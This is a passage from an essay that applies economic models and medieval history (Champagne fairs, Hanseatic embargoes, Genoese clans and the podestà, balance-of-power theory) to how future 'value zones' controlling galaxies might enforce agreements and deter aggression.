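In their model, two buyers, A and B, deal with the same seller every round and pay in advance. The seller can occasionally cut costs, perhaps by delivering late or sending a cheaper grade. Suppose the price is 10 and the goods cost the seller 5, so cheating one buyer saves 5. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a one-round boycott by one buyer costs the seller 4.5, while a boycott by both costs 9. Only a joint boycott deters the seller, but the buyers cannot meet to arrange one.

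Two buyers, A and B, can coordinate boycotts of a seller if a third party, such as a court, a guild or the village elders, offers a public standard of what is wrongful, even if it has no power to enforce that standard. After a bad delivery, A boycotts the seller for two rounds and announces which standard he is applying. If B joins in the second round, everyone expects joint boycotts under that standard from then on. If either buyer later fails to join one, the other concludes that the standard no longer suits that buyer, and the boycotts end. B therefore helps punish a wrong done to A to preserve his own protection, even if he cares nothing for A.

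B will do this only if the standard covers enough of the acts that he himself regards as wrongs against him. Hadfield and Weingast call this "sufficient convergence". The share of such acts that it must cover is at least

(1 − δ)/δ × [(1 − w)/w − P/(wV)],

where V is the value of the goods to the buyer, P is the price, and w is the chance in each round that the seller has an opportunity to cheat him. A needs a closer match, because he boycotts for longer and cannot be sure that B will follow. With V = 15, P = 10 and w = 0.2, the minimum shares are as follows.

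| δ | B, who joins | A, if sure that B will join | A, if B is as likely as not to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 38% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 69% | impossible |

Patient buyers will support a standard that fits them badly, because even partial protection is worth a great deal over a long future. Impatient buyers will support only a standard that fits them closely, and if buyers are impatient enough, none of them will risk starting a boycott.

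Hadfield and Weingast argue that a standard that can sustain such an arrangement will look much like law. It must serve the interests of both buyers and stay stable for as long as they expect to rely on it. It also needs a single arbiter with the last word, because if A and B classified the same delivery differently, A might mistake B's honest disagreement for desertion. The arbiter should be neutral and willing to hear about each buyer's circumstances, which no one else can know in advance. Hadfield and Weingast (2013) use the model to reinterpret historical cases in *Law without the State*. The model shows only that such an order is possible, not how people come to choose one standard over another.

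This is fairly encouraging for zones with different values, because no zone has to share another's values or care what happens to it. One zone might be devoted to ordinary human life, another to maximizing total wellbeing, and a third to protecting animals. All three would regard a failed delivery or a border intrusion as a wrong, so a standard limited to these wrongs would suit each of them well. Zones whose values never change would also be steadier partners than buyers whose needs shift from year to year.

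If the third zone wants the standard to forbid cruelty to animals everywhere, the other two might agree in order to keep its support, just as B boycotts a seller over deliveries that matter only to A. However, buyers in the model never have to obey the standard, because only the seller can break it, whereas zones would have to obey the rules they enforce. If the first zone farms animals, the ban leaves it worse off in every round, and it will accept only if the protection it gets in return is worth more than what it loses. An arbiter would also find it harder to be neutral about cruelty than about borders, because zones with quite different values can agree on whether a ship crossed a line, but not on whether a way of treating animals is cruel. A standard that all the zones would enforce would probably cover borders and deliveries in detail, but little of what happens inside a zone.

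That would leave many of the zones' inhabitants unprotected. Hadfield and Weingast point out that a standard only has to suit the people whose help is needed to punish violations. If two members of an elite can deter a seller by themselves, the standard may ignore wrongs against a peasant who buys from the same seller. Animals, and people with no say in how their zone is run, have no trade to withhold as punishment.

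### The Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues presented their model as an account of real events at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, where merchants from Flanders and France sold cloth to Italians who brought spices and other luxuries. According to the 1990 paper, merchants had developed their own code of laws, and the judges who applied it had little power over distant traders.

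Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, concluded that "there were no private judges". The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also go to town or church courts, which competed for their business. A priory in Provins that had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair regularly heard cases until midnight on the last day of that week. Merchants could appeal the wardens' decisions to higher courts, as a Genoese trader did in Paris in 1306.

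Some of this is compatible with the 1990 paper, which allows that a judge might be a local official and notes that the fairs jailed cheats they caught. Debtors who had already gone home were a harder problem. Masten and Prufer (2014) still describe a period when profitable trade arguably reached beyond the effective authority of Europe's small, fragmented governments.

The wardens look more like judges who cannot compel payment in their dealings with absent debtors. After about 1260, they wrote to the authorities where the debtor was staying and asked them to make him pay. After at least three failed letters, they could threaten to bar all merchants under those authorities from future fairs. In 1299–1300, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt. When the mayor decided that the Florentine owed nothing, the wardens threatened to exclude London's merchants rather than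 Florence's. Such threats had limited force. London put the wardens off for seven years in the 1290s, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

Edwards and Ogilvie found only two threats of this kind from the fairs' rise to dominance before 1260, and neither concerned an ordinary merchant's debt. They suggest that debtors usually paid because anyone who fled would lose the profits of all future fairs. The left side of the model's inequality is the same comparison. But a debtor who fled stayed away because the count's courts could arrest him if he came back. Other merchants did not have to look him up or refuse to deal with him, so the costly part of the model was unnecessary.

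Nobody could compel the count, however. He protected merchants, even well beyond his own borders, because the fairs made him rich. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, he threatened to bar all Piacenzan merchants unless the city compensated the victims. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285 and had other priorities. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Courts backed by force had kept merchants from cheating each other, but could not protect them from the ruler who controlled the courts. The merchants could at least take their business to Bruges, whereas a zone cannot move its galaxies out of a sovereign's reach.

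The evidence supports the idea of a common merchant law no better than it supports the private judges. The legal historian Harold Berman, quoted in *The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria*, wrote that an integrated body of merchant law emerged in the late eleventh and twelfth centuries. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that by the end of the eleventh century it gave much of Europe a uniform set of standards. But Edwards and Ogilvie report that legal historians have found no universally accepted rules for merchants' contracts. In medieval documents, "law merchant" usually meant a few procedures for quick hearings and acceptable proof, which varied from place to place.

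In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens (2015) argues that merchants had little need for a special law because local governments already protected their rights. Kadens also disputes, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, that a uniform customary law could have existed. Merchants did have customs, but in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, Kadens (2004) doubts that these could have regulated trade without public police power behind them.

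These findings undermine the 1990 paper's historical account but not its theorem, since the inequality holds whoever the judge is and wherever the court sits. They do remove the best-known evidence that people have run such a system on a large scale at a cost they could bear. The model also covers only one trading centre, which Milgrom and colleagues considered a weakness because a merchant who had not paid a judgment might trade somewhere else. It also assumes that the judge is never in danger. The counts of Champagne policed the fair towns and made treaties with neighbouring princes to protect the roads, but zones without a sovereign would need a record-keeper that the strongest zone could neither seize nor destroy.

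## Collective boycotts of a stronger party

No court could order the king of France to return the goods his officials took from Flemish merchants in 1297. Every medieval ruler who invited foreign merchants had similar power over them. He could promise them safety to attract their trade, then take their goods or let his subjects do so. Merchants could seldom retaliate with force, because the ports were far from home and the fortifications of the time favoured the defender. But they could stop coming, and the ruler would lose the tolls they paid.

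Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modelled this threat in 1994. Greif restates the model in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter of his 2006 book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*, and concludes that merchants often needed an organization that could both call an embargo and punish members who broke it.

### Why a few merchants cannot deter a ruler

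In the model, x merchants visit a city each season, and their trade has a total value of f(x). This value rises with x up to an efficient volume, x*, and then falls as merchants crowd each other out. The ruler collects a share τ of the value in tolls and spends a share c on protecting the merchants. He can save money by leaving some merchants of his choice unprotected.

Suppose x merchants generate total trade worth f(x) = x(2,000 − x). Trade peaks at 1,000,000 with 1,000 merchants, or 1,000 each. The ruler collects 10 per cent of trade in tolls, spends 5 per cent on protection and has a discount factor of 0.9. Abandoning one merchant saves him 50. If that merchant never returns, total trade falls by only 1, because the other 999 take over nearly all his business. The ruler then loses 0.05 a season after protection costs, which is worth 0.45 over all later seasons. This is far less than the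 50 he saves, so one merchant's threat to stay away does not deter him.

The victim's friends may also stay away. If ten merchants leave, the ruler loses 45 in later income, still less than the 50 he saved. A larger boycott could outweigh that gain, but in the model each merchant is vanishingly small. If the number who hear of an abuse is only proportional to the number of victims, the ruler can always choose a group of victims small enough to make the abuse profitable. A value zone would face this problem less often because it would be one of a handful of large partners, and the stronger party would lose a lot if it left.

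If all the merchants leave, the ruler loses 450,000 in later income, and he could save only 50,000 by abandoning every one of them. The threat of a complete embargo therefore deters him. In general, it does so if

c ≤ (τ − c) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ c/τ. In the example, δ has to be at least 0.5.

### Why merchants might break an embargo

A complete embargo needs someone to call it, because merchants from different towns heard news late and could disagree about whether a ruler had broken his word. In the model, a guild solves this problem by announcing the embargo to everyone.

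Announcing an embargo can be enough to keep merchants away if they expect the ruler to rob anyone who ignores it. Greif finds this expectation implausible, because when few merchants are left, each is too valuable for the ruler to risk losing. In the example, the ruler could credibly promise safety to about 941 merchants, even if each could punish him only by leaving. If that many kept trading, the embargo would cost him about 1,570 in later income. He would still abandon 50 merchants, because doing so saves him 2,500.

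Guilds therefore needed a way to enforce boycotts on their own members. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, so an expelled member lost the right to trade there. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a guild's ban could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others. Genoa banned trade with the Persian city of Tabriz in 1340, after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods. Three years later, a Genoese merchant fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest road home, through Tabriz. His father had to justify this to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise.

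The model also explains why powerful rulers let foreign merchants hold assemblies and elect their own consuls. Merchants who could act together to hurt a ruler had more reason to believe his promises, so they brought him more trade. The strongest of several value zones might likewise gain by helping the others organize against it.

### The embargoes of Bruges

German merchants obtained trading privileges in Bruges, the main market of Flanders, in 1252. They formed a Kontor, an association with its own elected aldermen. Over the next century they took part in three embargoes to make Bruges honour its agreements.

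| Embargo | Who took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1280–82 | The Germans and most other foreign merchants, who moved their trade to Aardenburg | Bruges made a new agreement but soon ignored it in its dealings with the Germans |
| 1307–09 | The Germans alone | Bruges kept the new charters, and trade grew for about fifty years |
| 1358–60 | The towns of the German Hansa, a league of trading towns | Bruges granted privileges in great detail |

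After the first embargo, Bruges respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards. Greif argues that Bruges could neglect the Germans' rights because the Kontor governed only the merchants in Bruges and had no power over others in Germany who might come to trade during an embargo.

This changed in 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship. The German towns stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to join the boycott, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. By 1307, the towns dealing with Bruges had shown that they could punish a member for refusing to take part.

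The third dispute began when Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa's first general assembly took control of the Kontor, and two years later the towns declared an embargo and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to divide the towns by offering privileges to Cologne, which refused, and to Kampen, a town outside the league, which accepted. Smugglers from Hansa towns and elsewhere also weakened the embargo (Dessí and Ogilvie 2003, *Social Capital and Collusion*). But grain ran short in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*.

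The sequence fits Greif's theory, since the Germans did better once they could discipline each other. But three embargoes are too few to separate the effect of organization from that of hunger. Genoa was also well organized, and its embargo of Tabriz had a worse result. In 1344 the ruler promised to repay the merchants and treat them well, so Genoa lifted the ban. The merchants who returned lost goods worth 200,000 lire to robbers, and many of them died.

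### Whether guilds had to punish their members

In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue that merchants would have obeyed an embargo even if the guild had no power to punish them. In their version of the model, the guild ends the embargo as soon as the ruler compensates the members he wronged. If he saved 2,500 by abandoning 50 merchants, he owes them about 2,780 a season later, which cancels his gain.

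Suppose some merchants break the embargo before the ruler has paid compensation. He does not need their goodwill, because paying would bring back all thousand guild members. He would also owe nothing more for abandoning them, because the guild does not protect embargo-breakers. His best plan is to leave them unprotected, which saves him money, and then settle with the guild. Merchants who foresee this stay at home. The expectation that Greif found implausible becomes reasonable once the ruler has a way to end the embargo, and the required patience is still c/τ.

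The guild would still have to limit its membership. If it protected every merchant, too many would come and crowd each other out. But each member earns more when fewer merchants share the trade, so members would want a smaller guild than is best for trade as a whole.

Von der Fehr and Harbord also show that the original result depends on how much a ruler saves by cheating. In the example, he saves 50, the average cost of protection, by leaving one merchant unprotected, but his costs fall by only 0.05 if that merchant stays away the next season. If cheating saved him only this marginal cost, the victims' own refusal to return would deter him whenever a complete embargo would, and a guild would be unnecessary. A guild is still needed if the ruler seizes goods outright, as in Tabriz.

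Merchants often asked for compensation before resorting to a boycott. In 1407 the English government negotiated payment for Hanseatic losses to English pirates to avoid an embargo. Still, the German towns in the 1284 boycott posted ships and expelled Bremen, so they evidently did not trust every merchant to stay away by choice.

### Guilds as cartels

Dessí and Ogilvie reject the view that guilds arose to protect merchants abroad. Most guilds consisted of local traders who dealt mainly with their own ruler, and all of them had privileges at home, including monopoly rights. In their model, a guild helps the ruler collect taxes. Suppose he could raise 100 from trade in a good year and 40 in a bad one, with both equally likely. He cannot tell which it is, so a tax collector can report a bad year every time and keep the difference. A guild that holds a monopoly can instead pay him, every year,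 30 in advance and 40 at the end. The ruler gets the full average of 70, and the guild recovers the money by charging customers more.

As guilds drove out competitors, they could bargain for a share of the profits. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, describes how rulers enforced guild monopolies in exchange for part of the proceeds. Guilds also attacked each other. In 1162 about a thousand members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople fought 300 Genoese rivals for two days and looted their goods.

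Greif replies that a cartel restricts trade, whereas trade grew after merchants obtained security agreements. Genoese trade with North Africa more than doubled after a treaty of 1161 that lowered customs duties only slightly. That growth shows the value of security, but Genoa made the treaty with a ruler who was its political ally, so the case is weak evidence about embargoes. Ogilvie gives examples of merchant privileges restricting trade. When the Hansa gained exclusive rights over the Skåne fairs in southern Scandinavia after 1370, English and Dutch merchants withdrew and the fairs shrank. When the Norwegian crown began to cut the Hansa's privileges in Bergen after 1440, merchants came from Holland and trade expanded.

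Both examples count against Greif's view that northern European trade prospered for generations under the Hansa after 1360, though he agrees that the league eventually crushed its competitors. A guild could discipline its members because membership was profitable, and exclusive rights helped make it so. The same rights that helped merchants hold a ruler to his word may therefore have harmed outsiders and customers.

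### Making a whole town liable

Towns also threatened each other with lost trade, usually over a merchant who had gone home without paying a debt. The creditor's town held every merchant from the debtor's town responsible. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif (2006) calls this the community responsibility system. It let strangers trade on credit even if they knew nothing of each other's past, did not expect to meet again and could not warn others about a cheat.

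Suppose a merchant from town B owes 110 to a lender in town L. The lender complains to L's court, which checks the claim, seizes the goods of every merchant from B and demands payment. The cost of the inquiries raises the debt to 120. If B's merchants expect to earn 50 a year in L, losing that trade would cost them 450 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, in addition to the seized goods. B's court therefore pays and recovers the money from the debtor. L's court returns the goods because its own lenders want the trade to continue.

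This also solves the last-round problem. An old merchant on his final journey has no future trade to protect, but the younger merchants of his town do, so their court will fine him for cheating. Greif argues that town courts treated strangers fairly because they served their towns' own merchants.

Sometimes the two courts honestly disagreed. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice claimed a debt from the heirs of a man in Pisa. Pisa refused to pay, and the Florentine court allowed her to retaliate against the whole town. Such conflicts usually ended after a limited time, and trade resumed even if nobody had paid in full. In Greif's model, both sides had to suffer because the lender's side could invent debts if the borrower's side always paid, and the borrower's side could deny real debts if the lender's side never retaliated.

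The practice was widespread. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention it. By 1256, towns with about 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that permitted and regulated the seizure of goods. Ogilvie reads such rules as attempts to contain a practice that merchants disliked because it put innocent traders at risk. As early as 1191, German and Scandinavian merchants demanded that Russian rulers ban it. The treaties are compatible with both views, since towns could rely on collective liability and still want to limit the damage.

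The system weakened in the thirteenth century as towns grew. Citizens no longer all knew each other, so people could more easily lie about where they came from. At the fair of St Ives in England in 1275, merchants from Leicester denied that a debtor named Thomas Coventry was one of them, but he then appeared and said that he was. Debtors also fled their towns more often, and between 1254 and 1298 Florence made at least twelve treaties that let other cities detain them. Rich merchants had reason to end the system because they could borrow on their own reputations, and a foreign court could seize their goods abroad for someone else's debt. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to abolish it.

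England abolished collective liability for debt in 1275 and gradually replaced it with royal law, although towns kept using the old system for decades. Germany had no central ruler strong enough to do the same. Creditors there sometimes hired a lord with an armed force to make a town pay, and Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

Value zones could hold each other liable in this way for a raid or a dangerous experiment by a private group. Each zone would then have a reason to police its own inhabitants, if the others could prove where the group came from. The penalty would also fall on inhabitants who had no part in the offence.

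### What the target has to want

In the model, the threat of an embargo deters the ruler only because he earns more from tolls than he spends on protection. The smaller that margin, the closer his discount factor δ must be to 1 for the threat to work. If he makes no profit from the trade, the threat cannot deter him, however patient he is.

Norway and Bruges gave in when they ran short of food. A target can hold out more easily if someone else supplies it. When Pisa stopped trading with Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Dessí and Ogilvie, who doubt that boycotts usually worked, accept that competition from other guilds mattered less when a guild's goods had no close substitute.

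A zone that controls a galaxy can supply its own matter and energy, and its technology may be as good as anyone's. It might still want new ideas or works of art from elsewhere, but these are easy to copy. If three zones refuse to share them but a fourth agrees to, the boycotted zone loses almost nothing.

A zone may also care about what happens inside other zones. If other zones have agreed to spare their animals because it values this, they could suspend the agreement when it crosses a border. Such a boycott would work even without trade between the zones, and no other supplier could replace what they withhold. But animals would suffer for an offence they did not commit, and the threat would be hard to distinguish from extortion. It would also have no effect on a zone that cares only about its own territory.

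Finally, a boycott deters a violator only if the lost trade is worth more than what the violator can take. A ruler who robbed a merchant gained once and lost tolls in every later season. A zone that seized a galaxy would gain its output in every later period, so the trade lost in each period would have to be worth more than that output.

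## Deterrence among a few armed powers

When a party would gain more by seizing territory than it would lose in trade, the others can protect that territory only by making sure an attacker would suffer losses in taking it. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) asked when parties can live this way for long. He used "anarchy" to mean a system in which they seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples included struggles between nations, gang wars in Prohibition-era Chicago, and California gold miners fighting off claim jumpers.

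### Producing and fighting

Suppose A and B live off a fixed stock of resources, such as land. Each uses part of what it holds to produce goods and the rest to fight over the stock. If A puts effort a into fighting and B puts in b, A's share of the stock is

aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. If A fights twice as hard as B, it gets 59 per cent of the stock when m is 0.5, 67 per cent when m is 1, and 80 per cent when m is 2.

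Anarchy can last only if m is below 1. Suppose both parties always spend half their resources on fighting, and A happens to win 60 per cent of the land. A can then fight 1.5 times as hard as B. If m is 0.5, A's share falls to 55 per cent in the next round and 53 per cent in the one after, so the two drift back to equality. If m is 2, A's share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96, and B soon disappears.

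Even when anarchy lasts, fighting can consume a large share of resources. The land a party wins supports its next round of fighting, so a small difference in effort compounds. In the long run, the ratio of A's share of the land to B's equals the ratio of the fractions of their resources they devote to fighting, raised to the power m/(1 − m), which is 1 when m is 0.5 and 9 when m is 0.9. Each party weighs the land it could win against the production it would give up, and N equal parties each devote a fraction m(N − 1)/(N − m) of their resources to fighting.

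| Decisiveness (m) | 2 parties | 3 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 86% | 89% |

Hirshleifer's second condition is that each party's income stays above what it needs to survive. If the stock can produce 100, each of N parties earns 100(1 − m)/(N − m). If each needs 10 to live, the stock supports five parties but not six when m is 0.5. When m is 0.9, even two parties earn about 9 each, so they cannot both survive.

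If either condition fails, anarchy may turn into a hierarchy under the strongest party or dissolve into what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone moves around consuming resources, like fish in the open sea. A group with a galaxy would hardly need to worry about subsistence, but the decisiveness of fighting would matter much more. A group that wanted to fill its galaxy with happy lives would also regret spending a third of it on weapons.

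These results hold when success in fighting depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that they change if success depends on the difference instead. Under the ratio rule, an unarmed party loses everything to a rival with a single soldier, so complete disarmament cannot last. It can sometimes last under the difference rule, because an unarmed party keeps part of the stock.

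The parties in Hirshleifer's model also consider only their current income. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, studied parties who plan ahead while they jointly build up a stock and compete for shares of it. In their model, more patient parties spend less on grabbing and more on building. But they also describe an earlier model, by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, in which concern for the future makes conflict worse, because whatever a party wins today increases its resources tomorrow. Territory adds to a party's resources in the same way, so patience could make two zones more aggressive even though it keeps two traders honest.

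Each side's internal politics also affect stability. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) replaces Hirshleifer's single actors with groups whose members each decide how much to contribute to the fighting. In this model, anarchy was stable even with m above 1, though it became easier to upset as m rose. A likely reason is that members leave the fighting to each other, so a group cannot press its advantage fully. A zone run by one AI with a fixed constitution would not be limited in this way.

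### The rival clans of Genoa

Medieval Genoa is a close historical parallel, because its leading clans could gain a great deal by cooperating but also had the means to attack each other. Greif used the city's annals and contracts to reconstruct how the clans kept the peace and why they sometimes failed. Soon after 1096, the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. For its large military ventures, the commune depended on two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, both descended from a tenth-century viscount.

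When the clans joined forces, they could raid foreign ports and ships. They could also win trading privileges, such as lower customs duties, from rulers who wanted Genoa's fleet on their side or at least neutral. Genoa did not raid the ports or ships of rulers who had granted it privileges, so its income from piracy fell as its privileges increased.

In Greif's model, if one of the two clans attacks the other and wins, it keeps all later income from the privileges, but joint piracy ends. Suppose the clans have even chances in a war, divide all income equally, and are patient enough to ignore the one-time cost of fighting. Suppose also that each spends 10 a year on arms, which a victor with no enemies could save.

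| | Privileges | Piracy | Each clan's income at peace | Average income after attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few privileges | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Many privileges | 200 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| Many privileges and an outside threat | 200 | 10 | 95 | 85 |

In the last row, a lone victor would have to spend 30 a year defending the city, while the two clans together can deter the outsider with the arms they already have.

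More privileges made the city richer but gave each clan more to gain from a war. The clans could respond by arming more heavily, but this was expensive, so each preferred to stop acquiring privileges before the city had the number that would have made it richest.

Genoa's history fits this prediction. The clans stopped cooperating after their first successes in the Crusades, and by 1143 they were fortifying their neighbourhoods against each other, although the city was at peace. By 1154 Genoa had far fewer privileges than Pisa, even though Pisa's population was at most 60 per cent of Genoa's. A single clan dominated Pisa and had no local rival to fear. Other differences between the two cities may have contributed, but Greif found nothing advantageous in Pisa's location that would explain its lead.

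In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to reassert control over northern Italy. The Genoese started building walls, and members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years. Over the next eight years the Genoese gained privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean.

The threat faded in 1164, when civil war resumed in Germany and the emperor failed to appear for a joint attack on Sicily. Genoa now had many privileges and no outside enemy, as in the second row of the table, and its clans went to war that year, fighting mainly in 1164–9 and 1189–94. Giving the dissatisfied clan a larger share of the income might not have prevented this, because the clan could also have used the money to buy more arms.

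### The podestà

In 1194 the next emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for his own invasion of Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to found a rival commune. The emperor's agent suggested appointing a podestà, an outsider who would govern the city as judge, administrator and military commander, and the consuls accepted. When the first podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose a successor without asking the emperor, and they kept appointing podestàs, usually for a year at a time.

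The podestà brought his own soldiers. He had to be strong enough to help an attacked clan defeat its attacker, but too weak to take the city for himself. In Greif's model, this weakness also kept him neutral. Suppose his wage is 100, control of the city would be worth 500 to him, and any fight costs him 30. If he fought one clan without an ally, he would win one time in ten.

- **Joining the attacker.** Once the attacker has won, it has no reason to pay him more than he could get by fighting it. This is a tenth of 500, less 30, or 20. Any larger promise is worthless.
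- **Helping the attacked clan.** If the two of them together win 80 per cent of the time, he can expect 80 of his wage, less 30, or 50. He therefore prefers to defend the attacked clan.
- **Fighting the attacker alone.** If the attacked clan does not fight, he can expect a loss of 20. The clan knows that he will not help unless it fights, so it fights.

A clan considering an attack therefore expects to fight both the other clan and the podestà, so it does not attack. But if the podestà had a 30 per cent chance of beating a clan by himself, the attacker could credibly offer him 120, and he would accept. The clans also had to be roughly equal in strength. If one became so weak that it and the podestà together would win only 40 per cent of the time, defending it would be worth 10 to him, and he would do better to join the attacker.

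Marriage or a shared business might have made a clan's promises to the podestà more believable, so the Genoese tried to prevent such ties. A council chosen by district selected him, to keep any clan from controlling the choice. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property, trade or socialise in the city, and he moved between neighbourhoods until he had an official residence. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any violations, and then leave with his soldiers. Many Italian cities hired podestàs, so he also had a reputation to protect, and Genoa had to pay him as promised if it wanted good candidates in future.

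Genoa's podestà system lasted about 150 years. The value of the city's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, up from 3 per cent over the previous three decades, and by 1314 it was more than 46 times its 1160 level. Greif's evidence for the podestà's incentives is mainly the close match between the city's rules and the conditions in the model. It is harder to tell how much of the growth came from the podestà, since other changes also helped trade.

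The podestà kept the clans from fighting but gave them no reason to disarm. He needed them to stay roughly equal in strength, and each wanted to be ready in case the other weakened, so they kept building up armed followings and teaching their members to avenge injuries. As the city grew richer, there was more to gain from seizing it, but the punishment for a failed revolt did not increase. Trade also enriched other families, who formed armed factions of their own. The system collapsed in 1339, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

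Value zones would have trouble finding such an outsider, because any power strong enough to matter would probably be a zone itself. The zones might build one together, perhaps an AI with a small fleet. Its strength would have to stay within narrow limits as the zones grew, and no zone could be allowed to control it secretly.

### Two, three or more powers

Genoa had also tried using a third clan to keep the balance. After 1154 the della Volta clan, which had married into both rival clans, helped them cooperate but eventually joined the Carmadinos' faction. A third party can protect the weaker of two rivals or help one destroy the other.

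Theorists of the balance of power have worked out when each of these happens. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, assume that each state wants as many resources as possible and that its resources measure its strength in war. In the simplest version, the stronger side always wins. Such theorists call a system stable if every participant survives, even if its members fight wars (Van Belle 1998, *Balance of Power and System Stability*).

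With only two parties, no bystander can help the victim. If the stronger side always wins, both are safe only while they are exactly equal, because any small gain by one allows it to absorb the other.

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, have 40, 35 and 25 units of resources. Any two can defeat the third, so A and B could attack C and divide its resources. But if A captured more than 10 of C's units, it would hold more than half the total and could then destroy B. B therefore has to stop A before that happens, even if this means changing sides to defend C, so C survives because A and B cannot trust each other.

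Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, analysed conflict among states as a game in which each state may attack, change sides or stay out. He found that when total resources are fixed, systems of two to five states can be stable, and that three is the most stable number by his precise definition of stability. Conflict of interest helps to preserve the system because each state must worry about what its allies gain. Wagner also found that every kind of system he studied has at least one distribution of power that brings peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal.

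Inequality can help deter war. Suppose A has exactly half of all resources, B has 30 per cent and C has 20. B and C together can hold A off but cannot defeat it. If A attacks C, B has to help C, because any gain would make A unbeatable. B cannot safely attack C either, since A could then take a little territory and pass the halfway mark. Nobody gains by starting a war. A threatened state can sometimes create this situation on purpose. In the earlier example, C could give 10 units to A, which would bring A to exactly half and leave C with 15. Wagner notes that this works only if B cannot respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise B could make C a better offer, and the two could join against A.

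Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *The Balance of Power*, distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has "system stability" if no state risks losing its sovereignty, and "resource stability" if the distribution of wealth and power can change only through uneven economic growth. In their theory, a state's survival depends on whether others might need it. If four states have 40, 30, 25 and 5 units of resources, any two of the three larger states hold a majority. The smallest never makes the difference between winning and losing, so no other state has a strategic reason to save it. If the four instead had 35, 30, 20 and 15, the second and third would need the smallest to defeat the first, so it could offer its help in return for protection. A small value zone might therefore be safer in a world where the large zones were closely matched.

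Wagner finds that the system may become less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. In the first three-party example, A and B could agree that A would take 10 units from C and B would take 15, leaving each with 50 and eliminating C. Without an enforcer, B has to fear that A will take more than its share, and Wagner thinks this fear is an important reason why victims survive. He suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany after the Second World War may be an example. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, but if two zones could sign an unbreakable agreement to keep the peace, they could also sign one to divide up a third.

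A victim has more possible allies when there are more powers. In a system of five equal parties, a victim needs two allies for a majority and has three bystanders to choose from. But with more bystanders, it is also less clear who should help. Suppose that a bystander loses 20 by joining the defence, that one helper is enough to stop the aggressor, and that each bystander loses 100 if nobody helps. A lone bystander will always help, but when there are several, each would rather leave it to another, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If they cannot coordinate and all help with the same probability, each must be indifferent between losing 20 and risking the loss of 100, so the chance that nobody else helps must be 20 per cent. Nobody at all then helps 4 per cent of the time with two bystanders and 16 per cent with eight.

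Coordination would reduce this risk, for instance if the parties agreed in advance that the victim's nearest neighbour must respond first. Three or four zones could easily assign this duty, but few others could step in if the responsible zone refused to act.

### A party stronger than all the others

If the stronger side always wins, no coalition can defeat a party that holds more than half of all resources. A party that expects a rival to reach this point may attack while it still can, so shifts in relative power can cause preventive wars. If it waits too long, its safety depends on what the rival wants and how much the rival would lose by conquering it.

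The divisions proposed for value zones could make one group overwhelmingly stronger than another from the start. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the total utilitarians get every accessible galaxy except the Milky Way, which goes to the majority. If strength depended on resources, the total utilitarians could take the Milky Way whenever they liked, unless distance protected it.

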